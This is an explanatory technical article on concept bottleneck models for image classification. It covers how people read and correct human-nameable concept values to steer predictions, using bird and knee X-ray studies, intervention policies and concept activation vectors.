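# Controlling Vision Models Through Human-Labelled Concepts, and What This Does for Safety

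## Concepts as a means of control: the basic model

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns a label, such as a species of bird or a grade of arthritis. Most current classifiers are neural networks, which consist of layers that each turn one list of numbers into another. A training procedure adjusts the layers' weights until the network labels many example images correctly. A concept bottleneck model is a neural network in which one layer holds estimates of properties that people can name. For example, the network first estimates whether a bird has a hooked beak and a striped chest, then computes the species from those estimates alone. Because each estimate has a known place in the network, a person can read it. A person can also overwrite it and have the network recompute the species, which makes the layer a possible means of control.

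These nameable properties are called concepts. A concept label records whether a concept is present in an image. A person or another model may supply the label. Concept supervision means training part of a network to match such labels.

### Why an ordinary classifier has no "bone spur" to change

*Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) begins with a radiologist who grades knee X-rays with a model's help. She sees a bone spur and wants to know whether telling the model about it would change the grade. An ordinary network gives her no way to do this, because it is trained "end to end", from pixels straight to grade, and nothing in the training favours representing bone spurs in any particular place. The network may well contain information about spurs, but mixed with everything else across hundreds of activations (the numbers that the layers compute for one image).

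Researchers can look for a concept in a trained network with a linear probe, a small classifier fitted after training to predict the concept from a weighted sum of activations. When Koh and colleagues did this on bird photographs, the probes got 9.3% of the concept labels wrong, against about 3% for networks trained with concept labels from the start. Even an accurate probe would only detect concepts, and Koh and colleagues saw no clear way to alter the activations to change one concept and nothing else.

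Adding concept labels to the training is not enough either, because control also depends on how the network uses the concepts. A multi-task network predicts the concepts and the label as two separate outputs. Overwriting "bone spur" in such a network does not change the grade, because the grade does not depend on the concept output. Another design feeds the label predictor both the estimated concepts and the image. Overwriting a concept then has some effect, but the predictor can still detect the spur in the image and partly undo the change. A path by which image information reaches the label without passing through the labelled concepts is called a bypass. The bottleneck design removes it by giving the label predictor only the estimated concepts.

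### The architecture

The idea predates the dominance of deep networks in computer vision. Kumar, Berg and colleagues (2009), in *Attribute and Simile Classifiers for Face Verification*, trained 65 classifiers for describable traits such as "eyeglasses" or "rosy cheeks". A final classifier compared the trait scores of two photographs to decide whether they showed the same person, and this cut the best earlier error rate on a standard benchmark by about 24%. In the same year, Lampert, Nickisch and Harmeling (2009), in *Learning to detect unseen object classes by between-class attribute transfer*, described 50 kinds of animal by 85 attributes. Their system could recognise an animal from its attribute description, without any training pictures of it. End-to-end networks then became more accurate than such systems, and the approach was used mostly in special applications until Koh and colleagues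 revived it in 2020 as a general method. Knab, Steinmann and colleagues (2026), in *What's in the Bottle?*, review more than 100 works on these models, over 80% of them exclusively about images.

In symbols, an image $x$ goes into a concept encoder $g$, which returns $k$ concept values, one for each concept on the list. The label predictor $f$ takes those values and returns the final label:

$$\hat{c} = g(x), \qquad \hat{y} = f(\hat{c}) = f(g(x))$$

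The hats distinguish estimates from the true concept labels $c$ and the true label $y$. Koh and colleagues build such a model with only small changes to an existing network. They resize one of its layers to have exactly $k$ units and add a term to the training objective that pulls each unit towards its concept label. After training, users need no concept labels because the encoder estimates the concepts.

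For yes-or-no concepts, the encoder produces an unbounded score, which a squashing function can turn into a probability between 0 and 1. In Koh's bird model, the label predictor is a single linear layer, so each species' score is a weighted sum of the concept values. As an invented example, suppose the predictor takes probabilities as input and "hooked beak" has a weight of +3 for an albatross and −1 for a tern. If a person raises that concept's value from 0.1 to 1, the albatross score rises by 2.7 and the tern score falls by 0.9, which may be enough to change the answer. The knee model uses a small three-layer network instead, so the effect of one concept can depend on the others.

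### Three ways of training

Training uses two measures of error. The task loss $L_Y$ is large when the final label is wrong, and the concept loss $L_C$ is large when a concept value is far from its concept label. Koh and colleagues compare three ways of combining them.

In independent training, $g$ learns to predict concepts from images, and $f$ separately learns to predict the label from the true concept labels. The two are combined only when the model is used, at which point $f$ receives $g$'s estimates of the concepts instead of the true labels it was trained on.

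Sequential training uses the same encoder but fits the label predictor $f$ to the encoder's own estimates, so $f$ can adapt to the encoder's typical errors. If the encoder often misses calcification, for example, $f$ can learn to rely less on the calcification estimate.

Joint training adjusts both parts at once and minimises a weighted sum over all training images $i$ and concepts $j$:

$$\sum_i \Big[ L_Y\big(f(g(x_i)),\, y_i\big) + \lambda \sum_j L_C\big(g_j(x_i),\, c_{ij}\big) \Big]$$

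The number $\lambda$ sets how heavily training penalises a wrong concept value relative to a wrong final label. The model becomes an ordinary network as $\lambda$ approaches zero, because the concept labels no longer affect training, and the result approaches that of sequential training as $\lambda$ grows very large. At values in between, training can move a concept value away from its label wherever this helps the final prediction.

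That freedom improves accuracy but sacrifices some control. Knab and colleagues say that joint training helps all components work together well but can cause leakage, where a concept value carries information beyond what the true concept label holds. Independent training is best suited to later correction, because a person who corrects a concept supplies the same kind of value that $f$ was trained on. But it requires concept labels for both parts of the model, which many projects do not have. None of the three methods has become standard.

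### Birds and knees

Much of the evidence about these models comes from CUB, a dataset of 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species that Wah, Branson and colleagues (2011) presented in *The Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011 Dataset*. Crowdworkers recorded 312 yes-or-no attributes for each image. The attributes fall into 28 groups, such as belly colour, which has 15 options.

The workers were not birders, and they disagreed about things like whether a belly was red or rufous. Koh and colleagues therefore took a majority vote within each species. For example, if more than half of the crows in the data are labelled as having black wings, every crow gets that label. They then kept only the 112 attributes that were present in at least ten species after the vote. Later work has largely adopted this version of the data. Its labels are consistent within a species, but they describe the species rather than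 the individual photograph, so a crow photographed from the front, with its tail out of sight, still has a label for its tail.

The knee data come from the Osteoarthritis Initiative (OAI), a long-running American study. It enrolled 4,796 people aged 45 to 79 and followed them with repeated imaging, according to the *Osteoarthritis Initiative* page from NIAMS, the US federal institute for arthritis research. Koh and colleagues used 36,369 observations, each of one knee at one visit. The label to be predicted is the Kellgren-Lawrence grade, a radiologist's rating of severity, which they reduced to four levels. Ten concepts describe bone spurs, hardening of the bone and narrowing of the joint space at different sites in the knee. Here the concepts are labelled separately for each X-ray, so two knees with the same grade can differ in their concepts. However, for most of the concepts, radiologists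 examined only participants who had reached a certain grade in at least one knee, and the researchers entered "absent" for everybody else.

### What the bottleneck cost in 2020

Koh and colleagues trained ordinary networks and all three kinds of bottleneck model on both datasets. The table gives their errors on held-out images. The knee figures are root mean square errors on a grade scale from 0 to 3.

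| Model | Species error, birds | Concept error, birds | Grade error, knees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 17.5% | 9.3% (probe) | 0.441 |
| Joint bottleneck | 19.9% | 3.1% | 0.418 |
| Sequential bottleneck | 24.3% | 3.4% | 0.418 |
| Independent bottleneck | 24.0% | 3.4% | 0.435 |

On the knee task, the bottleneck did not reduce accuracy, and the sequential model matched the ordinary network with about a quarter of the training data. Koh and colleagues call the results on both tasks comparable, but that is generous for the birds, where the independent model made over a third more mistakes than the ordinary network. The joint model closed most of that gap, but it is also the model whose concept values training may distort. Some of the bird test photographs may also not have been new to the networks, since Caltech warns that CUB shares images with ImageNet, the large photo collection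 on which Koh's networks were first trained. This is a smaller worry, which concerns the absolute numbers, and it should affect the ordinary network and the bottleneck models alike.

These results are from 2020, and some designs have since closed the gap. *Mixture of Concept Bottleneck Experts* (2026) reports 81.7% species accuracy on CUB for an ordinary network and 81.8% for a concept embedding model, a variant that represents each concept by a list of numbers instead of a single number. Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models*, still count the loss of accuracy among the field's open problems.

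Accuracy is a poor guide to whether a model relies on its concepts. Tapli and colleagues built bottlenecks from two purely linear stages, a common recent design, and replaced the concept names with random strings of letters or terms from Roman law. The models still classified more than 85% of images correctly on a benchmark of everyday pictures. This is possible because two linear maps in a row amount to one linear map, so the model can act as a plain classifier on the image features whatever the concepts in the middle layer are called.

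The bird results need a similar caution. *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* (Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues, 2026) compared the majority-vote labels with what crowdworkers had recorded for each photograph, and found that they agreed on only about 82% of image-concept pairs. An encoder that reported only what was visible would therefore score about 82% against the majority-vote labels. Koh's encoders scored about 97%, which suggests that they partly recognise the species and fill in its typical attributes. The audit also trained classifiers on the true per-image concepts alone, and the best of them named the species correctly 37.5% of the time. Saralajew and colleagues do not treat this as a ceiling, since the annotations are noisy and a yes-or-no label cannot record the degrees of redness an image can show. But a model that names the species correctly 80% of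 the time is relying heavily on information other than the recorded concepts.

### Incomplete lists, and how to measure what is missing

Two quantities from information theory help in saying how much a list of concepts leaves out.

Entropy measures how uncertain one is about something before learning it. For outcomes with probabilities $p_1, p_2, \dots$ it is

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$$

in bits. A concept that is present in half of all images has an entropy of 1 bit, like a fair coin. If it is present in one image out of ten the entropy drops to 0.47 bits, because "absent" is already a good guess. Two hundred equally common species give about 7.6 bits, so no list of seven yes-or-no concepts could ever tell them all apart. Tapli and colleagues apply the same formula to the scores that a whole list of concepts receives on one image, after rescaling the scores to sum to one. A low value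 means that a few concepts stand out, and they take this as a sign that the list suits the images.

Mutual information is the amount by which learning one thing reduces the entropy of another:

$$I(C;Y) = H(Y) - H(Y \mid C)$$

If a bird is equally likely to belong to any of four species, there are 2 bits of uncertainty about its species. If two of the four have hooked beaks, learning whether the bird has one leaves two candidates, or 1 bit of uncertainty. The mutual information between "hooked beak" and species is therefore 2 − 1 = 1 bit. The mutual information between species and the day of the week someone took the photograph would be zero or close to it.

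A concept set is incomplete if it leaves out information in the image that is needed to predict the final label. For the four species, "hooked beak" alone is one bit short. Adding "striped chest" completes the set if stripes separate the two species in each pair. Knab and colleagues point out that the bottleneck design depends on an unstated assumption of completeness, which means that once the concepts are known, the image provides no further information about the label. If the assumption fails, either the model loses accuracy or the missing bit passes through the concept values as leakage. For instance, the beak value might be 0.7 for one hooked-beaked species and 0.9 for the other.

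An incomplete set of concepts affects control as well as accuracy. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) reports experiments on CUB with all 112 concepts and with a reduced list. Every type of model benefited from having its concept values corrected when the list was complete, though one barely did, and several types no longer benefited when the list was reduced.

That work treats the 112 concepts as complete, while Saralajew and colleagues call CUB incomplete. Both descriptions are defensible because they concern different labels. The majority vote gives each species a unique pattern of 112 values, so the pattern identifies the species by construction. The concepts a person can see in one photograph are far from enough to do this. A user who corrects concepts by looking at the picture has only those visible concepts to work with, so results on "complete" CUB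 probably overstate what such a user could achieve.

### Three points of control and four tests

People can control a model during training by choosing the concepts and supplying the labels. The choice of concepts also limits what people can control after training. Koh and colleagues dropped eight knee concepts, including cysts, because almost no X-ray in the data showed them, so a radiologist cannot enter a cyst in the finished model. Supervision also controls the model indirectly. It moves concept values towards their labels on the training images, but the final prediction need not depend on those values, as the multi-task network shows.

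Once the model is in use, a person can change a concept value for one image. For example, the radiologist sets "bone spur" to present, and $f$ recomputes the grade for that X-ray. A person can also change the model itself for all images. The linear label predictor for birds has 22,400 weights, one for each pairing of a concept with a species, and setting one to zero removes that link from every later prediction. A mistake in editing a weight therefore recurs until somebody notices it, while a mistake in correcting one image affects only that image's prediction.

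These interventions affect only the model, not the world. Koh and colleagues give the example of swelling, which accompanies arthritis but doesn't cause it. Entering the true amount of swelling can make the predicted grade more accurate, because swelling is good evidence of arthritis. This doesn't imply that reducing the swelling would make the joint healthier.

A change of any of these kinds amounts to control only if the output responds to it, the response is in the right direction, other behaviour stays the same, and all three conditions hold on images that differ from the training images.

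At a minimum, a model's answer should respond when someone changes its concept values, and incorrect values test this as well as correct ones. In the experiments of *Concept Labels Are Not Enough* (2025), models that seemed to depend more on their concepts gained more from correct values and lost more from incorrect ones. The larger loss is a good sign, because a model whose answer hardly changes when someone enters incorrect values is probably basing it on something other than the concepts.

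Whether changing concept values improves a model's predictions needs a separate test, because a model can respond to the changes and become less accurate. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) reports that standard bottleneck models may make more errors after several concepts are set to their true values, even though such corrections would be expected to improve predictions or at least do no harm.

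A change should leave other behaviour as it was, but what this requires depends on the kind of change. When a user corrects "bone spur" on one image, the model's estimate of the joint space should not change too, unless the user wants linked concepts to change together. When a user edits the whole model, predictions unrelated to the edited concept should stay the same. This is hard to guarantee if information can bypass the concepts. Koh and colleagues considered adding a direct path from image to label to make up for an incomplete list of concepts, but noted that nobody could then change a single concept cleanly, because the direct path might carry information about the same concept.

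The last test concerns distribution shift, a systematic difference between the images used in training and those seen in use. This happens when a knee model trained on one hospital's X-rays is used at another hospital with a different machine. The concept encoder may then be wrong about bone spurs far more often. Corrections that used to work may also fail if the concept values now fall outside the range on which the label predictor was trained. Koh and colleagues tested one shift in 2020 by placing birds on new backgrounds, but they reported only label and concept errors and did not check whether correcting a concept still helped.

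## Correcting concept values on a single image

A concept intervention replaces one or more of a model's concept values for a single image with values that a person supplies. The user reads the values that the encoder has produced for the image and overwrites the ones she thinks are wrong. The program then reruns the label predictor $f$ on the edited list. It does not rerun the encoder, so the concepts she left alone keep their predicted values. If $S$ is the set of corrected concepts, the new prediction is

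$$\hat{y}' = f(\tilde{c}), \qquad \tilde{c}_j = \begin{cases} c_j & \text{if } j \in S \\ \hat{c}_j & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

As an invented example, suppose a model chooses between species A and species B from two concepts, "hooked beak" ($c_1$) and "striped chest" ($c_2$). Its label predictor computes the margin by which A beats B:

$$m = 2c_1 + 3c_2 - 3$$

For one photograph, the encoder returns 0.9 for the beak and 0.2 for the chest. The margin is 1.8 + 0.6 − 3 = −0.6, so the model answers B. The user sees stripes on the chest and sets $c_2$ to 1. The margin becomes 1.8 + 3 − 3 = 1.8, and the answer changes to A.

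With a linear predictor like this one, a correction moves the margin by the concept's weight times the change in its value, here 3 × 0.8 = 2.4. If the user had corrected the beak from 0.9 to 1 instead, the margin would have risen by only 0.2 and the answer would still be B. So a correction changes the margin most when the predicted value is far from the true value and the concept has a large weight.

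Researchers usually test this procedure with a program, instead of a person, that looks up each concept's label in the dataset. The results below all come from such simulations, which assume that the person correcting the model makes no mistakes.

### What number to write in

In the example the concept values are probabilities, so "present" means 1. But the sequential and joint bird models of Koh and colleagues pass unbounded scores to the label predictor. The squashing function turns a score of 0 into a probability of 0.5, a score of 3 into about 0.95 and a score of 7 into about 0.999. No finite score gives exactly 1, so there is no obvious number to enter when a user says a concept is present. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* describes the general problem, which is that a bottleneck model defines how to turn an internal value into a concept estimate, but not how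 to turn a known concept back into an internal value.

As a rule of thumb, Koh and colleagues set a concept that is present to the 95th percentile of its scores on the training images, and an absent one to the 5th percentile. This keeps the new value within the range that the label predictor was trained on. They call the choice ad hoc and suspect that it partly explains why corrections helped these models less than the independent one. To check, they trained a joint model whose label predictor received probabilities. Corrections then worked better, but the species error without any corrections rose from 19.9% to 22.4%.

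The percentile rule can also move a value the wrong way. If the encoder has given "striped chest" a score above the 95th percentile, a user who confirms the stripes will lower the score. *Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (Vandenhirtz, Laguna et al., 2024) raises this problem and proposes a different rule, which depends on its model of how concepts vary together.

Many concepts are alternatives to one another. The bird data, for example, have separate yes-or-no concepts for red wings, black wings and so on, and someone who looks at the wing can answer all of these at once. If she set only "black wing" to 1 while the model still had "brown wing" at 0.8, the label predictor would receive a combination that hardly any bird in the training data shows. Koh and colleagues therefore correct the bird concepts in groups, so that one answer about wing colour sets every wing-colour value. Some later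 experiments count corrections by single concept and others by group, so their totals are not directly comparable.

### The 2020 baseline

For the knee X-rays, Koh and colleagues fixed the order of corrections in advance. They corrected each concept on its own in a held-out set of images, measured how much the grades improved, and sorted the concepts by that improvement. Correcting the first two concepts reduced the grade error from above 0.4 to about 0.3.

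The effect of corrections depended on how the model was trained. The independent model performed slightly worse than the others without corrections but better once all ten concepts had their true values, as its training on true concept labels would suggest. There is thus a trade-off between accuracy without corrections and intervenability, the degree to which correct interventions improve the final prediction. In a joint model trained with very little weight on the concept labels, corrections slightly increased the error. A later section examines this failure.

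Corrections also helped less, for reasons Koh and colleagues could not explain, when they replaced the knee model's three-layer label predictor with a single linear layer. The two models had been about equally accurate before correction.

On the birds, corrections also reduced the error substantially, but only after the simulated user had corrected several groups of concepts. Koh and colleagues chose the groups at random, so many of the concepts were probably irrelevant to the bird in the picture. They also call these results optimistic, because the simulated user supplies the species' majority-vote labels and never misjudges a concept. The knee results are more realistic in that most of the corrected values came from a single radiologist, while the grades came from two readers, with a third to settle certain disagreements. Koh and colleagues therefore suggest that one radiologist working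 with the model might do better than either alone, though they add that only careful studies with people could show this.

### Which concept to correct first

An expert's time is expensive, and few users will check 112 values for every photograph, so it helps to have a selection policy, a rule for choosing which concept the user should check next. Shin, Jo and colleagues (2023) compared several of these policies against a random-order baseline in *A Closer Look at the Intervention Procedure of Concept Bottleneck Models*.

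A simple alternative is to start with the least certain concept, the one whose predicted probability is closest to 0.5. In the two-species example that is the chest, since 0.2 is closer to 0.5 than 0.9. The rule needs no extra computation, but it does not account for how much the concept affects the answer. A concept at exactly 0.5 would come first even if its weight were zero, in which case correcting it could not change the answer.

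Another policy estimates the effect on the label. The user's answer is unknown in advance, so the program tries both possible answers and weights each by the model's own probability for it:

$$s_i = (1-\hat{c}_i)\, D(\hat{y}_{c_i=0} \,\|\, \hat{y}) + \hat{c}_i\, D(\hat{y}_{c_i=1} \,\|\, \hat{y})$$

Here $\hat{y}_{c_i=1}$ is the prediction after setting concept $i$ to 1. $D$ is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another and is zero when they are the same. If the squashing function turns the margin in the example into a probability for species A, the original margin of −0.6 gives 35%. Setting the chest to 1 would raise this to 86%, and setting it to 0 would lower it to 23%. The likely answer for the beak, "present", would raise the probability only from 35% to 40%. The scores are about 0.14 for the chest and 0.02 for the beak, so the chest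 comes first again, this time because of its effect on the prediction.

This policy has to rerun the label predictor $2k+2$ times for $k$ concepts, or 226 times for the birds. Shin and colleagues timed one run of their label predictor at about 0.03 milliseconds, while the dataset's records imply that a crowdworker took about 0.7 seconds per concept. Human time is therefore the main expense unless the models are very large or the labour very cheap. Espinosa Zarlenga, Weller and colleagues (2023) raise a more serious objection in *Learning to Receive Help*, which is that a large expected change in the prediction need not be a change towards the right answer.

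Shin and colleagues' main claim is that an informed policy can leave less than a tenth of the error that random order leaves after the same number of corrections. Their detailed comparisons for the birds show a smaller gain. Halving the species error took 43 corrections in random order and 12 when the least certain concepts were corrected first. At 0.7 seconds per correction, that is about 30 seconds of work against 8. A tenfold ratio is easiest to reach late, when the better policy has brought the error close to zero, so the saving in corrections is probably the more useful figure for anyone planning to use such a model.

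The advantage also shrinks under other conditions. When whole groups of concepts were corrected at once, halving the error took 11 of the 28 groups in random order and 7 when the least certain groups came first. On SkinCon, a set of 3,230 photographs of skin disease with concept labels from experts, the best policy that a user could apply was to choose concepts by their expected effect on the label. It beat random order by less than the best policy did on the birds. Even with every concept corrected, the average error on SkinCon remained around 29%, and for models that had not been trained independently, corrections raised the error. The ranking of policies also changed. On the birds, a policy that favours the largest expected drop in the label's uncertainty did worse than random order when the training was sequential or joint. A policy therefore needs testing on the model and data at hand.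 Sharing a budget of corrections across a batch of images, so that hard images receive more than easy ones, helped more consistently.

Shin and colleagues also found two flaws in how earlier work had simulated corrections. One is that Koh's procedure sets a concept to 0 if the photograph does not show it, so a black tern with hidden wings receives the value "wings not black". To measure the effect, Shin and colleagues used only images for which the encoder had predicted every concept correctly, so corrections should have changed nothing. The species error rose steadily with each "correction" and ended more than seven times as high as it started. Users should therefore leave the predicted value unchanged when they cannot see the body part.

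The other flaw is the majority vote, which gives all birds of a species the same concept labels. Most black terns in the data have black underparts, but some have white ones. For those birds, the model tends to name the species correctly only if someone sets the underparts to black, which is wrong for the bird in the picture. When Shin and colleagues trained on the labels recorded for each photograph, correcting concepts in random order or starting with the least certain did not reduce the species error at all. This seriously limits what the bird results in this section show, because a majority-vote correction uses the value typical of the right species and so gives the model part of the answer along with the concept.

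### Letting one correction update related concepts

The basic procedure applies each correction only to the concept the user corrects. If a user tells the model that a bird is mainly yellow, the estimate for "yellow crown" does not change, even though yellow birds often have yellow crowns. The user then has to correct the crown separately.

Singhi, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Intervention Efficacy via Concept Realignment in Concept Bottleneck Models*, add a small network between the concept values and the label predictor. It takes all the concept values, including the user's corrections so far, and revises those the user has not corrected, leaving the corrections fixed. They train it by simulating sequences of corrections on the training images and penalising it at every step for values that differ from the concept labels. Training needs no labels beyond those already used for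 the bottleneck model, which can stay frozen. The policy that selects which concept to ask about next also uses the revised values, so the user is less likely to be asked about a concept whose value can largely be inferred from an earlier answer.

On the birds, a sequentially trained model reached 93.9% species accuracy after about 16 corrections with realignment and about 24 without. On Animals with Attributes 2, a set of 37,322 pictures of 50 kinds of animal, it reached 98% after 12 corrections with realignment and 19 without. Realignment helped the concept values even more. On the animals, it cut the concept loss tenfold after about 16 corrections, compared with more than 60 without it. The gain was small on a set of celebrity faces with only eight concepts, where the model stayed below 38% accuracy even with all eight corrected. Realignment works best with the correction policy used in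 training. When corrections were made in random order, a module trained on least-certain-first corrections did noticeably worse than one trained on random corrections.

Vandenhirtz and colleagues build the links between concepts into the model explicitly. Their encoder does not give each concept a single score. It describes all the scores together by a multivariate normal distribution, or joint Gaussian, which extends the bell curve to several quantities at once. The distribution has a mean $\mu_i$ for each concept's score and a covariance $\Sigma_{ij}$ for each pair, which is positive if the two scores tend to be high together. When a user's correction moves the score of concept $i$ from $\mu_i$ to $\eta_i'$, a standard formula gives the new mean for every other concept $j$:

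$$\bar{\mu}_j = \mu_j + \frac{\Sigma_{ji}}{\Sigma_{ii}}\,(\eta_i' - \mu_i)$$

Suppose "mainly yellow" has a mean score of −1 and a variance $\Sigma_{ii}$ of 4, and its covariance with "yellow crown" is 2.4. A correction that raises the "mainly yellow" score by 3.9 also raises the "yellow crown" score by (2.4/4) × 3.9, or about 2.3. If the "yellow crown" score was −0.5, it rises to about 1.8, and its probability rises from 38% to 86% without anyone having to answer a question about the crown.

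The size of the correction now matters more, because an extreme value would shift the other concepts sharply and override what the encoder found in the image. The new rule for the overwritten value therefore allows only scores that are plausible under the model's own distribution and lie on the correct side of the original estimate. Among those, it picks the one that best fits the user's answer. With a 95% limit, a single score can move by at most 1.96 standard deviations, which is the shift of 3.9 in the example above. The label predictor still receives a 1 for the corrected concept, because the score is used only to update the other concepts.

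Training such a model from scratch is not always possible, for instance if the original data are no longer available. In *Post-hoc Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models*, Hoffmann, Laguna and colleagues (2025) freeze an existing bottleneck model and train only an added module that supplies the covariances. They tested it on the birds, correcting the least certain concept first. The area under the curve in the table is roughly the average species accuracy as corrections go from none to all of the concepts.

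| Model | Species accuracy, no corrections | Area under the correction curve | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary bottleneck | 67.4% | 0.955 | 7,204 s |
| Stochastic, from scratch | 65.5% | 0.967 | 8,134 s |
| Post-hoc module | 68.4% | 0.968 | 740 s |
| Post-hoc module, trained with corrections | 68.2% | 0.970 | 14,084 s |

The times for the post-hoc modules do not include training the bottleneck model they extend. If that model must also be trained, the simpler module saves almost no time over the full stochastic model, so its advantage is for bottleneck models that already exist. Switching the simpler module off restores the original model's predictions exactly, which Hoffmann and colleagues consider useful for a medical system that a regulator has already approved.

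The area under the curve does not show how quickly a model improves in the first few corrections, which matters to users. The stochastic model trained from scratch initially improved faster than the post-hoc versions. The version trained with corrections overtook it only after about 20, more than most people would make on one image. The choice of replacement value can also cancel the benefit. Hoffmann and colleagues trained the version with corrections using values close to 0 or 1. When they used Koh's percentile rule on it instead, the area fell from 0.971 to 0.904, well below that of the ordinary bottleneck.

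### Practising corrections during training

Ordinary bottleneck models are trained without corrections, so the label predictor first receives a mixture of estimated and true concept values when somebody corrects the model in use. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues argue that some models respond badly to correct values because nothing in their training rewards responding well.

A simple remedy is to replace a random selection of each training image's predicted concept values with the true ones, and then measure the label error as usual. Training then penalises the label predictor if it ignores the corrected values and gets the species wrong.

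The method came out of work on concept embedding models. Such a model computes two lists of numbers for every concept, $\hat{c}_i^{+}$ for "present" and $\hat{c}_i^{-}$ for "absent", and mixes them according to the estimated probability $\hat{p}_i$:

$$\hat{c}_i = \hat{p}_i\,\hat{c}_i^{+} + (1-\hat{p}_i)\,\hat{c}_i^{-}$$

A correction sets $\hat{p}_i$ to 1 or 0, so the label predictor receives one of the two lists unmixed. Both lists still come from the image and can contain information beyond the concept itself.

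Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues see two weaknesses in purely random corrections. Every concept is equally likely to be corrected, which is not how a sensible user would proceed, and a wrong label costs the same after ten corrections as after none. Their intervention-aware model therefore learns a selection policy together with everything else. In training, the policy imitates a rule that knows the right species and always picks the correction that raises its probability most. After a sequence of $T$ corrections chosen by the policy, the training objective combines the label error before and after:

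$$L = \frac{L_{\text{before}} + \gamma^{T} L_{\text{after}}}{1 + \gamma^{T}}, \qquad \gamma \geq 1$$

If $\gamma$ is 1.1, for example, the error after ten corrections makes up 72% of the total. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues report that the resulting model clearly outperformed earlier ones when it received corrections and remained competitive without them. Singhi and colleagues later added realignment to this model too. With realignment, it needed about 11 corrections instead of 20 to cut its concept loss fivefold, but species accuracy improved less, perhaps because the model already made good use of each correction.

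This kind of practice needs no extra concept labels, but it can make training much slower. In every pass through the data, Hoffmann and colleagues corrected a random fifth of the concepts 20 times for each image. As the table shows, this took 19 times as long as training the same module without corrections, and the area under the curve rose only from 0.968 to 0.970.

Training a model with corrections helps much more when the label predictor has other information to rely on. In *Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models*, Marcou, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026) cut the bird concepts from 112 to 22 and added unlabelled variables to carry the information that the shorter list leaves out. A joint Gaussian covers both, so correcting a concept also updates the unlabelled variables that vary with it. With 20 unlabelled variables, corrections improved species accuracy whether or not the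 model had been trained with them. With 500, a model trained without corrections barely changed in accuracy, however many concepts were corrected. When Marcou and colleagues added a training penalty for wrong labels after all the concepts had been set to their true values, the model with 500 variables responded to corrections about as well as the one with 20. The larger model needs 136,503 variances and covariances, compared with 903 for the smaller one, because the number of covariances grows with the square of the total number of concepts and unlabelled variables.

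## Steering a network that was trained without concept labels

The corrections described so far need a network with a concept layer, and most image classifiers have none. Retraining one as a bottleneck model requires concept labels for the training images, and retraining a very large network may require too much computation. It would be simpler to find a concept in the trained network's activations and change it there. Koh and colleagues saw no clear way to do this in 2020. Later methods can do it, but they only partly prevent side effects. In some networks, the changes do not improve the predictions.

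### Concept directions

*Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) defines a concept by examples. A user collects pictures that show the concept, such as striped objects, and a set of random pictures, then records the network's activations $z$ at one layer for each picture. The user trains a linear classifier on these activations to give a score $v \cdot z + b$ that is positive for striped pictures and negative for the others. The vector $v$ is perpendicular to the classifier's boundary between the two sets, so a step along $v$ raises the stripe score more than a step of the same length in any other direction. Kim and colleagues call $v$ a concept activation vector. Computing one is the most common way to obtain a concept direction, a direction in the activations along which a concept becomes more or less present.

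The next step measures how a label responds to a small move in that direction. If $h_k(z)$ is the score that the remaining layers give to label $k$, the sensitivity for one image is

$$S_k = \lim_{\epsilon \to 0} \frac{h_k(z + \epsilon v) - h_k(z)}{\epsilon} = \nabla h_k(z) \cdot v$$

Suppose a knee network has only two activations, $z_1$ and $z_2$, at the chosen layer, and its later layers compute a severity score of $3z_2$. The gradient of the score is then $(0, 3)$. If the direction for "bone spur" is $v = (0.8, 0.6)$, the sensitivity is 0 × 0.8 + 3 × 0.6 = 1.8, so a small step towards "bone spur" raises the severity score.

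Kim and colleagues summarise a whole class by reporting the share of its images for which the sensitivity is positive. This share does not reflect the size of the effect, so a concept that raises the zebra score by a negligible amount in every zebra picture gets the maximum of 1.

Any set of pictures, even a random one, produces a direction. Kim and colleagues therefore repeat the procedure, typically 500 times, with different random pictures, and keep a result only if the shares differ consistently from 0.5. In one layer, this test removed a spurious finding that dots mattered for zebras. The method needs few examples. With 30 pictures per concept from a search engine, they found that "arms" mattered more to the label "dumbbell" than other concepts did, which fits earlier evidence that a network had learned to represent dumbbells with an arm attached.

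Kim and colleagues also checked the sensitivity measure against what networks relied on. They trained four networks on pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with a word written in each picture, varied how often the word was wrong, and then tested the networks on pictures without words. Accuracy on cabs stayed high, so the networks must have relied on the picture, and the measured sensitivity to the picture was high too. For cucumbers, reliance on the picture differed between networks, and the sensitivity followed it closely. This is good evidence that the measure can track what a network relies on, but the experiment was small and the two candidate concepts, picture and word, were easy to separate.

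In a medical test, the method explained why a network that graded diabetic eye disease often rated mild cases as moderate. The network's "mild" label was sensitive to a type of aneurysm that doctors associate with a higher grade. The doctor who reviewed the results said she would like to tell the model to give these aneurysms less importance for mild cases, but a sensitivity score offers no way to do that.

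### Editing activations to match a person's answer

*Beyond Concept Bottleneck Models* (Marcinkevičs, Laguna and colleagues, 2024) uses the probe to correct a network's predictions on individual images. The method needs concept labels only for a validation set, which can be much smaller than the training set. It has three steps.

First, they train a probe $q$ on the validation set to predict the concepts from the activations $z$ at one layer. When a user then supplies concept values $c'$ for an image, the program searches for new activations $z'$ that the probe reads as $c'$ and that stay close to the original ones:

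$$z' = \arg\min_{\tilde{z}} \; \lambda\, L_C\big(q(\tilde{z}),\, c'\big) + d(z, \tilde{z})$$

Here $L_C$ measures the disagreement between the probe's reading and the user's values, and $d$ is the distance between the old and new activations, usually Euclidean. A larger $\lambda$ gives more weight to agreement with the user. The remaining layers, $r$, then compute a new answer $r(z')$.

In one example, a network labels a photograph of a grizzly bear as an otter. The probe gives "fierce" a value of 0.08 and "timid" a value of 0.91. The user sets "fierce", "muscle" and "walks" to 1 and "timid" to 0, and the network then labels the photograph as a grizzly bear.

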